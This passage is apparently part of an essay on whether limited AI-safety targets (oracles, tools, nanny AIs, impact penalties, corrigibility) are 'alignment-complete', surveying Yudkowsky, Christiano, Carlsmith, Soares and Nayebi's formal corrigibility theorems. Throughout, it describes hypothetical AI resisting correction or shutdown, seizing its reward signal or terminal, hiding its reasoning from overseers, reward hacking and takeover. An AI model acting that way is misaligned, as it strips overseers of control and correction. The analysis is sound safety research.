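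Suppose the designers score the tool on whether users end up with accurate predictions. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone, with nothing spent on treatment. If the designers instead score the tool on how good the outcome is, it may tell users something false because believing it would lead them to act well. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He wanted to show that "just make suggestions" is too vague to serve as a specification.

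His argument has three steps. First, a tool must choose which plans to show and how to explain them. Second, if the tool is superhuman, a bad rule for making those choices could be catastrophic. Third, finding a good rule takes the same knowledge and skill as building a Friendly agent. The third step is the weakest. He defended it by comparing the work to optimising sales for an orange company, a skill that would serve a banana company equally well because it doesn't depend on the fruit. He similarly expected a tool and an agent to be much more alike inside than outside.

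Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. If the policy looked harmful, people would adjust the program and try again. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can only maximise something calculated from its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody knew how to make it aim at anything in the outside world. The problem remained even for the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could specify a program that aimed to make gliders (small patterns that move across the grid) without fixing in advance how it must represent the grid. This is the best evidence in the exchange for a shared obstacle, because people would have to specify the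 goal whether the program printed its plan or carried it out.

Still, Yudkowsky claimed only that the two projects overlap, saying he would hire "mostly—though not quite exactly" the same kind of team for either. The LessWrong entry goes further and argues that the many ways a tool could choose catastrophically "require it to be FAI-complete". In his reply, Yudkowsky instead applied that term to a "philosophical AI" that could start from people's muddled ideas about ethics and decision-making and arrive at good ones. He reasoned that you could "just ask it" which AI to build. This is the same containment argument as for the oracle, but it is stronger here because a philosophical AI can't avoid questions of value by being narrow.

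### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the nanny AI as a way to gain time. Muehlhauser and his MIRI colleague Anna Salamon responded in a paper on the intelligence explosion, and other people later reported their verdict with varying confidence. As Hallquist quotes them, they defined FAI-complete to mean that to build a nanny AI "you may need to solve all the problems" that a full Friendly AI poses. An early version of Alignment Forum's *Fai-Complete*, according to its revision history, described the pair as "noticing" that a nanny AI is FAI-complete and said that building one would "require" solving those problems. An editor softened this to "argued" and "could require". The entry still says they argued that a nanny AI *is* FAI-complete, though Muehlhauser, replying to Hallquist, wrote that it "may be".

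Hallquist noticed a further ambiguity, between two claims:

- If you can build a nanny AI, you can build a Friendly AI.
- If you have built a nanny AI, you have built a Friendly AI.

If a nanny AI is itself a Friendly AI, then anyone who can build a nanny AI can build a Friendly AI, but the ability to build both would not make them the same system. A firm that can build a suspension bridge can probably build a crane, but its bridge is not a crane. Muehlhauser went from saying that a nanny AI may be FAI-complete to saying that it is "thus really full-blown Friendly AI", and Hallquist objected that this does not follow. If the two take the same knowledge to build but are different systems, people could still choose to build the nanny AI because mistakes in it would do less harm.

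Neither the wiki nor the comments explain why a nanny would need so much, but some reasons are easy to see. It would have to tell a dangerous research project from a university course, and stop the dangerous one without hurting or unduly controlling the people involved. It would also have to recognise when a safer AI was ready to take over. These tasks require a good deal of judgement about what matters to people. But recognising a safe AI may be easier than designing one, just as it can be much easier to check that an assignment satisfies a formula than to find one that does. The argument therefore suggests that building a nanny may be as hard as solving the whole of alignment, but it would need another step to show that it is.

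### Limiting side effects

Another proposal is to let an AI pursue a task but penalise it for changing anything else. Yudkowsky discussed a crude version in 2008, in which the AI answers questions and counts any other effect on the world as infinitely bad. But its hard drive has to spin, and a spinning drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it. Every option would then be infinitely bad, so the AI would have no basis for choosing between them. The designers therefore need a measure of which effects count.

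Participants in a later forum discussion worked out a more careful version. In their design, the AI is in a sealed box with a random switch that decides whether its actions have any effect. The AI's penalty is the difference, averaged over chance events, between how the outside world would go in the next hour with the switch on and with it off. Averaging removes effects that nobody could predict, such as those of a spinning drive. After thirty minutes, people erase everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read only after the hour ends. An AI that wants to seize control of its reward signal now has a reason not to try during that hour.

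The proposal answers the objection about hard drives, but critics had others. Its designers still have to define "the box", "the hour" and "the difference between two worlds" so precisely that the AI can't exploit a loophole, and even the person who proposed this version doubted that they could. The penalty also leaves out the largest effect, what people do after they read the answer. Extending it to later effects creates a new problem. Suppose the AI predicts that its answer will lead a researcher to leave her partner. To keep its impact low, it would have to reunite them, by whatever means it had. One participant concluded that such an oracle would take "almost all" of the research that a Friendly AI needs. This shared-obstacle argument is strong on the work of defining terms, but "almost all" means the oracle could still be easier.

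### One obstacle behind every approach

Each argument so far applies to a particular design. A more general approach is to look for a single difficulty that explains all the failures. One researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents calls this difficulty the "hard core" of alignment, a phrase they prefer to "complete problem". There may be many complete problems, and the reasons they are complete may be obscure, so finding one might teach us very little. A hard core would be more useful if someone could describe it narrowly enough to simplify the problem.

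The argument starts from a way of solving alignment that nobody can yet use. Scan a person's brain, run the scan on a computer, and let the simulated person pause the world whenever she needs time to think. The result is a machine that has her preferences and can out-think her. Brain scanning is decades behind AI, however, so a machine will have to learn a person's preferences instead, without damaging them as it learns. The researcher then argues as follows:

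1. Nobody can write down in advance what it means to be aligned with a particular person. Even picking out the person is difficult. If we define her as whoever uses a certain terminal, the machine could take over the terminal and become its own master.
2. The machine must therefore learn this relationship, and learned behaviour is often fragile. An image classifier that learned to recognise cats from indoor phone pictures may fail when someone mounts it on a drone.
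3. A person's preferences are much harder to learn than the look of a cat, because no single observation reveals them. The machine has to act, watch what happens and adjust, so it must become competent before it fully understands what she wants.
4. Engineers normally deal with fragile learning by trying a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. But a competent machine whose goals are slightly wrong has a reason to prevent the correction.

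The author concludes that competence undermines the process that would have corrected the mistakes, and connects this to known results in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In some environments, a learner that explores enough to guarantee the best long-run behaviour must make catastrophic mistakes along the way.

The difficulty counts as the hard core only if it affects every known approach, and the author considers several. If researchers try to read a machine's thoughts, a misaligned machine has a reason to make them unreadable. If they reward good reasoning as well as good results, the machine may learn to produce thoughts that only look good. Systems that just make predictions seem less likely to interfere with their own training, but the author thinks they are also much less useful. Narrow oracles pose the same dilemma between safety and usefulness,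 and the same middle range remains open. The author also grants that more cautious learning systems are not hopeless.

A critic in the comments objected to the first step, arguing that nobody has to write a formula for a person because language models already understand the words that identify her, just as an image classifier can recognise a cat without a formula. The author replied that further training by reward may shift the meaning of those words in the model towards whatever earns the most reward. This changes the question from whether people can specify the target to whether a learned target survives later training, which experiments can address.

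Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint about the whole field in his 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard bit he stressed most was that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. An AI that holds false beliefs about chemistry will see its plans fail and can learn from the failure. If its goals differ slightly from the ones its designers intended, nothing in the world corrects them in the same way. Soares reviewed several research plans, including one for building truthful AI, and argued that most didn't address this difficulty.

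Besides completeness proofs, complexity theory has results about obstacles that many approaches share. Theorists have proved that whole families of techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP, so researchers know to set those techniques aside. Soares and the "hard core" author are looking for similar results in alignment, but they offer only informal arguments.

### "Alignment-complete" in use

The term "alignment-complete" is rare and has no agreed definition. The most explicit definition is in Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), a response to an essay arguing that each generation of controllable AIs could help control the next. Samin's definition is about AIs that do alignment research, not about corrigibility or honesty. He argues that aligning a superhuman system takes a certain amount of difficult human thought, and that any AI able to produce that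 much thought in a short time would itself be superhuman. He therefore calls aligning such an AI an alignment-complete problem, and says that whoever solves any problem in this class will "essentially solve alignment down the line".

This resembles the hardness half of a completeness claim. But Samin hedges with "essentially" and "down the line", and doesn't say how much work it would take to get from one solution to the other. In complexity theory, a reduction has to keep that work small. Samin also doesn't say what would put a problem in the class.

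One reader called the definition tautological, since any solution to alignment would count as alignment-complete. The reader also offered a counterexample, an AI that is superhuman at proving theorems and does nothing else, which researchers use to settle mathematical questions that matter for alignment. The reader questioned why that AI should be as hard to align as a general superintelligence, when each lemma in a long proof can be much easier than the theorem.

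Samin replied that a theorem-prover could speed up the mathematics but could not understand what the research was for, so it could not contribute to the hardest part. He also claimed that if a the task requires more than some number of hours of difficult human thought, building a safe system that could do it within, say, twenty years would take at least as many hours. If that were true, automation would save no human effort on the part of the problem that matters most. Another commenter called this overconfident, because checking work often takes less time than producing it, as when a referee reviews a paper. Samin's claim depends on whether people can check alignment research much faster than they can do it, and he did not estimate how long either takes.

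## The case that some targets are easier than full value alignment

The view that a limited AI would be easier to make safe is at least as old as the opposing view. In December 2005, three years before Yudkowsky described oracle designs as FAI-complete, Michael Wilson joined a discussion of the question on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other future technology. Wilson had been studying how to build an oracle. He thought it was harder than it looked, but it still seemed to him "much easier" than any of Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI.

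Wilson accepted much of the shared-obstacle argument but still judged an oracle the easier target. He did not think an oracle would be safe, because anyone who asked it for a plan would be letting it reshape the world through them. This raises a slightly weaker form of the problem of getting an AI to understand what people intend. He called the idea of making an oracle generally available "hopelessly naive", because some fool would soon ask it how to build a more powerful AI for personal ends. But he expected that cautious researchers who built one in secret would reduce the risk of a Friendly AI project.

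In *Re: Passive AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) replied that he had no settled opinion, but he suggested why an oracle might be easier. Its designers could tell it to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print ten pages. That seems easier to specify than remaking the world according to humanity's extrapolated volition. It would work only if someone could also find safe rules to prevent crude disasters, such as the oracle turning the universe into computing hardware. People could then ask it for drugs to cure cancer, or for advice on building a more ambitious AI.

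Bostrom's last suggestion resembles Yudkowsky's containment argument. Both thought a safe oracle could help people build a Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky concluded that the oracle must be very hard to build, while Bostrom concluded that it might be a good place to start. Bostrom also asked less of the oracle. He wanted its advice rather than the finished code, so people would still have had to do much of the work.

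### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

Christiano makes a similar argument about corrigibility. He claims that it has a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that a system can start from many different points and still settle into it. He expects an AI that starts out roughly corrigible to become more corrigible over time, because it will help people correct it.

Corrigibility may be an easier target than full value alignment because a nearly corrigible AI would help to correct its remaining faults. Suppose a warehouse AI wants its managers to stay informed and in control, but tends to play down the drawbacks of its plans. If it notices this habit, it will tell them, and it won't resist when they retrain it. The retrained AI will have a milder version of the fault and will help to remove that too, so the error would shrink. Now suppose an AI running a region's water supply has almost the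 right values but cares too little about the river. By its own values, a correction would make things worse, so it has a reason to prevent one, and the error could last.

The claim depends on how quickly correction removes faults compared with how quickly new capabilities add them. Suppose an AI's fault scored 20 points, and each round of correction removed 30 per cent of what was left. After ten rounds, about 0.6 points would remain. If the AI also became more capable each round, and this added 1 point of fault, the total would settle at about 3.3 points. If correction removed less than new capabilities added, the fault would grow. Nobody has measured these rates, and they may differ from one fault to another. A tendency to reassure people that nothing is wrong, for example, weakens the correction process itself.

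If Christiano is right, solving one subproblem, corrigibility, leads to something close to a solution of the whole. Defenders of alignment-completeness rely on a reduction in the same direction, but Christiano treats it as good news. He also needs only an AI that is corrigible enough to begin with, whereas an ordinary reduction requires a solver that answers every instance of the subproblem correctly. Rough corrigibility could be much easier to achieve than perfect corrigibility, even if perfect corrigibility is as hard as full value alignment.

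The process might stop short of full value alignment. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense can still make moral mistakes. He also grants that people with a corrigible AI would have to keep their own values from getting worse as they deliberate. One critic argued that an AI with a poor understanding of its users would either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is, and that he hoped this skill would improve along with the AI's other abilities. His argument also relies on the disputed assumption that an AI can be roughly corrigible before it knows much about human values.

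### Carlsmith's lower standard

People can also make the problem easier by asking for less. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that discussions of alignment often aim for an AI that we would be happy to give almost unlimited power, and that this is more ambitious than necessary. By his definition, people have solved the alignment problem if:

- they have avoided a "bad takeover", in which AIs seize power against the intentions and interests of their designers and users;
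- they have built superintelligent agents of the kind that could take over;
- they have access to the main benefits of superintelligence; and
- they can get a significant part of those benefits from these agents.

"Access" means that people could have the benefits if they chose to. A society that could use its AIs to end a disease, but doesn't, would still meet the condition. The AIs don't have to share human values, because people might get good work out of them by limiting what they can do. The methods also don't have to work on every later, more powerful AI. Carlsmith admits that this is an unusual definition of solving alignment.

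Carlsmith's standard is lower than full value alignment because it depends on the situations that AIs actually face. He observes that many human personal assistants might betray their employers in some far-fetched situation, and we employ them anyway. An AI with similar limits could meet his conditions if people kept it out of such situations. He also thinks that large numbers of fast AIs, each only somewhat smarter than a person, might provide many of the benefits at less risk. In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he hopes to control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their work to make the next generation safe. If Samin is right about AIs that do alignment research, this approach would save little work.

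The deepest objection concerns ethics. Carlsmith argued that people could meet his standard without very sophisticated philosophy. In everyday life, hardly anyone knows much about other people's "values on reflection", meaning what they would value after thinking long enough under good conditions. He also doubted that there is one correct answer about what those values are. In his view, there are only the values you would reach through various processes of reflection, and you have to decide which process to trust.

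A critic disputed both points. The critic argued that people can get along without knowing what each other would value on reflection because they rarely put each other into completely unfamiliar conditions, whereas a superintelligence might. The critic also argued that the claim that there is no single correct answer is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. If that position is correct, establishing it would be the kind of philosophical achievement that Carlsmith said we could do without. The critic was unsure which metaethical theory is right and didn't want humanity to stake its future on one.

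This weakens Carlsmith's argument more than his definition. People can prevent AIs from seizing a power grid without agreeing on metaethics. But deciding which takeovers are "bad" still requires value judgments. Another commenter imagined AIs with strange goals that gradually and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and political power while humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith answered that whether this was a bad takeover would depend partly on how good the resulting future was. He was also tempted to count only uncooperative ways of gaining power, which would remove the need to judge that future. This narrower definition would make the target easier to specify, but it would cover less of what people worry about.

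Other critics argued that people could not stay in control for long, even with obedient superintelligences. One group's safe AI doesn't stop another group from building a dangerous one, and the most ruthless users might win. If so, humanity may eventually need full value alignment. That wouldn't make the easier target as hard to reach, though, and a few decades of help from obedient AIs might make full alignment more attainable.

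### The cost of agreeing about many objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to measure the difference between targets mathematically. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty. How well an objective is met depends on which of D possible states the task is in. The agents start with different beliefs and update them as they exchange messages. They finish when their expectations on every objective differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi calls this ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement.

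Nayebi (2025) first considers agents that cooperate, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. He proves that, in the worst case, N such agents with M objectives must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as M × N² × log(1/ε), where a smaller ε means greater precision. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this lower bound, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples it, while extra precision adds comparatively little. In the slides for his talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, he explains that if something is already inefficient for ideal agents, we should avoid it in practice.

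The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Suppose one agent knows a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and another agent has to estimate it to within ε. With b bits, the first agent can send at most 2ᵇ different messages, so the second can make at most 2ᵇ different estimates. Each estimate is close enough for a range of values 2ε wide. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, these ranges must together cover at least that fraction of the possible values, so b must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε). Nayebi works out a case in which this is the minimum for each pair of agents.

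With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is log₂(47.5), or about 5.6 bits. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If every pair has to settle every objective separately, as the worst case requires, the totals are:

| Number of objectives | Minimum bits for ten agents |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,250 |
| 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| 2⁵⁰ (one for each state of 50 yes-or-no features) | about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Five objectives require 200 times fewer bits than a thousand, but 250,000 bits is only about 31 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only in a case like the last row, where people need a separate objective for every state of the world. Nayebi gives this as an illustration of the worst case, and concludes more generally that aligning AI to all human values is intractable. His theorem doesn't establish that human values require a separate objective for every state.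 People who argue about how to share a river, for example, usually apply the same few principles to many different droughts, so they can infer something about the next drought from an agreement about this one.

The agents may also know a lot before they start. Comments on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of his two papers, discuss whether the bound matters when pretraining a language model on huge amounts of text already supplies about 10¹⁵ bits. Not all of those bits concern human values, but they are much easier to get than answers from human overseers.

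Nayebi's other results depend more on D, the number of states. If the agents can use only certain kinds of messages, the number of bits grows roughly as M × N² × D. If they have limited computing power and learn by sampling, the number of computing steps can grow exponentially with D. In one of his examples, such agents could need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, and a better procedure could be much faster.

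The results on D don't favour small targets as clearly as the results on M. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) concludes that with many states and limited samples, reward hacking is inevitable somewhere. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. Training will miss some rare states in which mistakes are very harmful. This is true whether an AI has five objectives or a thousand, so Nayebi recommends concentrating on the states that matter most for safety.

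### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi's second paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), offers corrigibility as a small target that avoids the problem of too many objectives. It uses a definition that Soares and three colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and doesn't try to get the button pressed. It builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

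Nayebi first shows how an agent that maximises a single reward can fail. Shutdown gives it zero reward forever, so it avoids shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing. If it can also replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any real one, it will do that. He instead gives the agent five separate objectives and ranks them *lexicographically*, which means that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

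The simplest setting is a one-round game. The assistant has an action in mind and can take it immediately, bypassing the off switch, wait for the human to approve it or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off. It can also send the human a message. The table gives the five objectives and a set of weights that satisfies Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and +1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1.

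| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 34 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if other options stay open, otherwise down to −1 | 21 |
| The task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

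If the assistant waits but everything else goes as badly as possible, it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, for a total of 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10. If it acts at once and everything else goes perfectly, its total is −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, so waiting is always better. Similar comparisons show that it should tell the truth and keep its impact low. This is Nayebi's exact guarantee for one round, leaving aside successors, and it holds even if the human responds irrationally.

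The assistant still maximises one number, the weighted sum of its scores. It is corrigible because the designers chose bounded objectives and gave waiting a large enough weight, and much of the result follows directly from those choices. The one-round game also doesn't let the assistant rewrite its reward, and such rewriting caused many of the problems in the earlier result. The proof assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message with no impact penalty.

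A real assistant would have to learn these objectives, so Nayebi also bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has too much impact. With the example weights, if the assistant plans perfectly and its learned total is never off by more than 0.001, this probability is at most about 4 per cent. If the total can be off by 0.01, the limit is 44 per cent, and at 0.1 the formula guarantees nothing. The example weights only just meet the conditions. Designers could improve these figures by spacing the weights further apart, but errors in the heavily weighted objectives would then count for more. The theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history, although the abstract gives it as a mean squared error. An assistant with a very low average error could still be badly wrong in a rare emergency.

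The guarantee for many rounds is weaker. It depends on the discount factor, which measures how much the assistant values the next round relative to this one. Designers can meet the conditions by adjusting the weights only if this factor is below one third, or below a still lower threshold if the smallest impact penalty is small. Otherwise, Nayebi says, they must cap the rewards. An assistant with a factor of 0.3 values a reward ten rounds away at less than a hundred-thousandth of the same reward now, so it hardly plans ahead. The upper bound on the probability of failure rises in proportion to the errors, as Nayebi emphasises, but also exponentially with the number of rounds. For ten rounds and a factor of 0.3, the formula multiplies the one-round errors by about 73,000. A separate result limits the gradual loss of human control, but over ten rounds it guarantees only that the probability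 of complete loss stays below about 95 per cent.

Corrigibility in Nayebi's sense also doesn't guarantee good results. In one of his examples, doing the task is worth −2 and not doing it is worth −1, but the human approves everything. A perfectly corrigible assistant waits for approval, gets it and does the harmful task. To guarantee a benefit in the one-round game, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever that is expected to be better, and that being switched off is not harmful on average. The human therefore supplies the judgement about what is worth doing. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds for assistants with learned objectives, but his stated condition requires every safe round to be worth at least the maximum possible task value, and even then the formula leaves no room for error.

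Two further limits apply outside the game. If an attacker has altered an agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm could solve the halting problem. Nayebi shows that inspectors can still check an agent efficiently over a fixed number of steps. The other limit is that an assistant would be tiresome to use if it waited for approval before every action. In his slides, Nayebi suggests training a classifier to recognise actions that don't need approval. His theorem doesn't cover actions taken without approval, and the classifier would have to judge which of them are safe.

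Before Nayebi claimed all five properties, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had described agents that satisfy them and a sixth. It also describes an agent that provably has all of these properties but is still less corrigible than its designers would like. A formal version of corrigibility may therefore be easier to achieve partly because it leaves out some of what people want from a corrigible AI.

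### What a difference in cost would prove

If Nayebi's model were correct and human values required an enormous number of separate objectives, full value alignment could not be reduced to corrigibility using only a few bits. Otherwise, people could solve corrigibility with few bits, apply the reduction, and get full value alignment with fewer bits than the lower bound allows. This would be an argument against alignment-completeness, and a more precise one than Wilson's impression that an oracle was easier.

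A corrigible AI might still only postpone the need to give it information. Each new drought might raise questions that the people running the water supply would have to answer, and over several decades they might send the AI as many bits as they had avoided sending at the start. But they could at least learn from one drought before the next, and switch the AI off if it went wrong.

The larger doubt is that the model may leave out the hard part, which is getting an AI to care about the chosen objectives in the first place. The agents in the first paper are cooperative from the start, and the assistant in the second comes close to maximising the objectives its designers chose. Soares and the "hard core" author worry about how to produce such an AI. A large weight on deference is useful only if the trained AI cares about deference. Nayebi regards learning the five objectives accurately as an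 ordinary machine-learning problem of data and generalisation, while many defenders of alignment-completeness regard it as most of the alignment problem. If making an AI care about five objectives is nearly as hard as making it care about a thousand, choosing the smaller target saves bits but removes little of the total difficulty.

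## What an alignment-completeness claim would have to state

Nayebi measures the difficulty of alignment in bits of communication, Samin in hours of hard human thought, and Yudkowsky mostly in what a team would have to understand before it could build anything. Full value alignment might be far harder than corrigibility on one of these measures and about equally hard on another, so the two sides sometimes argue about different claims. This suggests a third view, that "alignment-complete" does not yet express a claim that could be true or false. "AI-complete" has long had the same problem. John McCarthy (2007), who named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote in *AI-completeness*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, that he thought the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete".

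### The problems and their solutions

It is possible to say what an exact claim would look like. Three things specify an alignment problem:

- the *capability level* of the AIs that people want to build;
- the *target condition* that those AIs must meet, such as corrigibility or full value alignment;
- the *failure rate* that people will tolerate.

A solution is a method that produces AIs at that level that meet the condition, apart from the tolerated failures. It has to be a method because a single AI could behave well by luck.

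*The alignment problems*, a forum essay, similarly recommends dividing alignment into many concrete problems, each to find a way to train a particular good behaviour in a particular scenario. The essay also shows why the capability level matters. If the AI may be arbitrarily capable, a critic can object to any strategy by supposing that the AI predicts and counters it, which makes the problem unsolvable by definition.

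People who don't state the capability level they mean can also misunderstand each other about progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared. It also quotes a remark that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman. Both claims can be right because they concern different capability levels.

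It is also unsettled what would count as solving the whole problem. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, lists several standards stricter than his own. "Safety at all scales" means being able to keep moving safely to ever more capable AIs. "Fully competitive safety" means keeping up with developers who take extreme risks. "Permanent safety" means never losing control at any later time, and "complete alignment" means AIs with almost perfect motives. In an earlier version he admitted that the standard "can be quite hazy". A subproblem might be complete for one of these standards but not for another. For example, a method for building obedient AIs could keep a careful company safe for the next decade but do nothing about a reckless competitor.

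The failure rate means little until someone says what it is a rate of. If an AI that runs a water supply makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in a million badly wrong, it will make a bad mistake about once every three years. That would be excellent for an AI that corrects spelling, but unacceptable if one bad decision could poison a city.

### Stating the two halves

With these parts we can write out one claim in full. Let S be the problem of building AIs that answer questions about as well as the best human researchers could, and that give a false or manipulative answer at most once in 100,000 questions. Let V be the problem of building AIs far more capable than any human that pursue what humans value without needing later correction, where at most one AI in 1,000 goes wrong. Finally, choose a budget of B hours of extra human work. The claim that S is alignment-complete then has two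 halves:

- *Hardness* (V reduces to S): anyone who has a method that solves S can get a method that solves V with at most B more hours of work.
- *Membership* (S reduces to V): anyone who has a method that solves V can get a method that solves S with at most B more hours of work.

Nobody could test this claim today, but it is definite enough to be wrong.

The hardness half of the claim must hold for every method that solves S, including ones nobody has thought of. Many arguments in the alignment literature cover much less. In these arguments, a careful team would have to learn a great deal about human values to build a safe oracle, so it could then build a Friendly AI. But another team might get a safe oracle by trial and error without learning much about values. A reduction in complexity theory treats the solver as a black box, so it makes no difference how the solver was built. An argument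 based on what the builders would have learned needs the extra premise that nobody could succeed without learning it.

The failure rate S allows also has to be compatible with the one V allows. Suppose getting from S to V requires asking the question-answerer 2,000 questions, and one bad answer could spoil the result. If one answer in 100,000 is bad, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 2 per cent, twenty times what V allows. Either the people asking must be able to catch bad answers, or S needs a stricter failure rate, which makes it a harder problem.

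Membership isn't automatic, even though S is supposed to be a part of V. An AI that runs a region's water supply wisely is not a question-answerer, so its builders would still have to make one. They could reuse their method with a different target, but that might fail if the method works only on AIs capable enough to understand people very well, since S calls for less capable ones. They could also ask the aligned AI to design a question-answerer, and it would presumably agree if it judged that people wanted one and would be better off with it.

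Most writers argue only for hardness. The arguments about oracles, tools and nannies all claim that solving the part would solve the whole, and hardly anyone argues the converse. Hardness is enough for a writer who wants to warn that S is not an easier first step. But "complete" also means that S is no harder than V. Without membership, S could be harder than the whole problem, and a researcher who believed in full value alignment would have good reason to give up on S. Everyday usage blurs the difference. LessWrong's entry on AI-completeness applies "AI-complete or AI-hard" to any problem whose solution is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence, as if the two terms meant the same thing.

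### McCarthy's candidate and Shipman's reply

The 2007 thread includes a problem that may have hardness without membership. McCarthy's candidate for an AI-complete problem was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language with expressions for "every", "some", "not" and "if", and a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its other words refer to. For example, "If there is someone whom everyone trusts, then everyone trusts someone" is valid. The converse, "If everyone trusts someone, then there is someone whom everyone trusts", is not valid, because in a group of two people who each trust only the other, everyone trusts someone but nobody is trusted by everyone.

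Many other problems reduce to this one. To find out whether some axioms prove a theorem, a mathematician could join the axioms into one sentence and ask whether "If the axioms are true, then the theorem is true" is valid. McCarthy imagined a solver that could also find an example whenever a sentence says that one exists. He argued that it could solve any problem that people can formulate in first-order logic, including problems that use set theory, and so nearly all of mathematics.

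Joe Shipman replied the next day that the problem appeared to be AI-hard, but that it was AI-complete only if the "human computer version" of Church's thesis fails. According to this version, people cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. No Turing machine can decide validity. A machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one for each valid sentence, but no method can identify every invalid sentence so that the search can stop. If the thesis is true, people can't decide validity either, and the problem falls outside the class of problems that human intelligence can solve. It would then be AI-hard but not AI-complete, just as the halting problem is NP-hard but not NP-complete.

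Shipman was probably right about membership, and McCarthy's argument for hardness covers only problems that people can formulate in logic. Nobody knows how to formulate "write a good novel" that way, and translating many practical problems into logic may be most of the work of solving them.

Yudkowsky's argument about oracles has the same weakness as McCarthy's candidate if we take its first premise literally. An oracle that correctly answered *any* question would give us the code for a Friendly AI. But no AI could be such an oracle, because it would have to decide validity and solve the halting problem, and solving V would not make that possible. The unlimited oracle is therefore alignment-hard without being alignment-complete. Membership becomes plausible again if we limit the oracle to questions that an AI of its capability could answer. But then a supporter of the claim has to show that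 the limited oracle could still provide a Friendly AI's code, and an oracle about as capable as a good human researcher might not be able to.

### What the reduction may use

How many subproblems are complete depends heavily on what people are allowed to do with a solution. Timothy Chow, who opened the 2007 thread, called a problem AI-complete if the methods for building something that solves it would also let us build something that solves any problem requiring intelligence. He noted that this differs slightly from an ordinary reduction, because the thing that solves the first problem may be no use for the second. Tic-tac-toe was his clearest example of a problem that fails the test. We know how to build a perfect player, but those methods give us no clue how to build a program that does original mathematics.

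In alignment, a reduction could take at least three forms. It may use only the AI that meets S, or the methods that produced it, or the further research that this AI could do. The table applies each form to a safe AI that only proves theorems and to one that can do the work of a good alignment researcher.

| The reduction may use | Does a safe theorem-prover yield V? | Does a safe research assistant yield V? |
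|---|---|---|
| the AI itself, unchanged | no | no |
| the methods that produced it | probably not | disputed |
| the AI's own research | only if the remaining problems are mathematical | yes, if people can trust or check its work |

If the AI that meets a minimal target must also satisfy V itself, almost no minimal target is complete. People propose these targets because they demand less than V, so an AI that meets one usually won't satisfy V. The exceptions are targets that already include V, described in other terms, such as an oracle that always knows what we ought to do.

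The answer is much less clear if the methods have to carry over. Yudkowsky's comparison between orange sellers and banana sellers was an argument about methods, since he expected the skills used to build a safe tool to work equally well for building a safe agent. To judge whether he was right, we would need to know how much a team can change a method before it counts as a new one, which neither Chow nor writers on alignment have specified.

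If the AI is allowed to do the remaining research, almost any useful target becomes complete, provided the AI is capable enough. In *Alignment MVP*, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable AIs. His reason was that humans may not be able to find a permanent solution to alignment without help. OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in 2023. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the company's new team aimed to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years.

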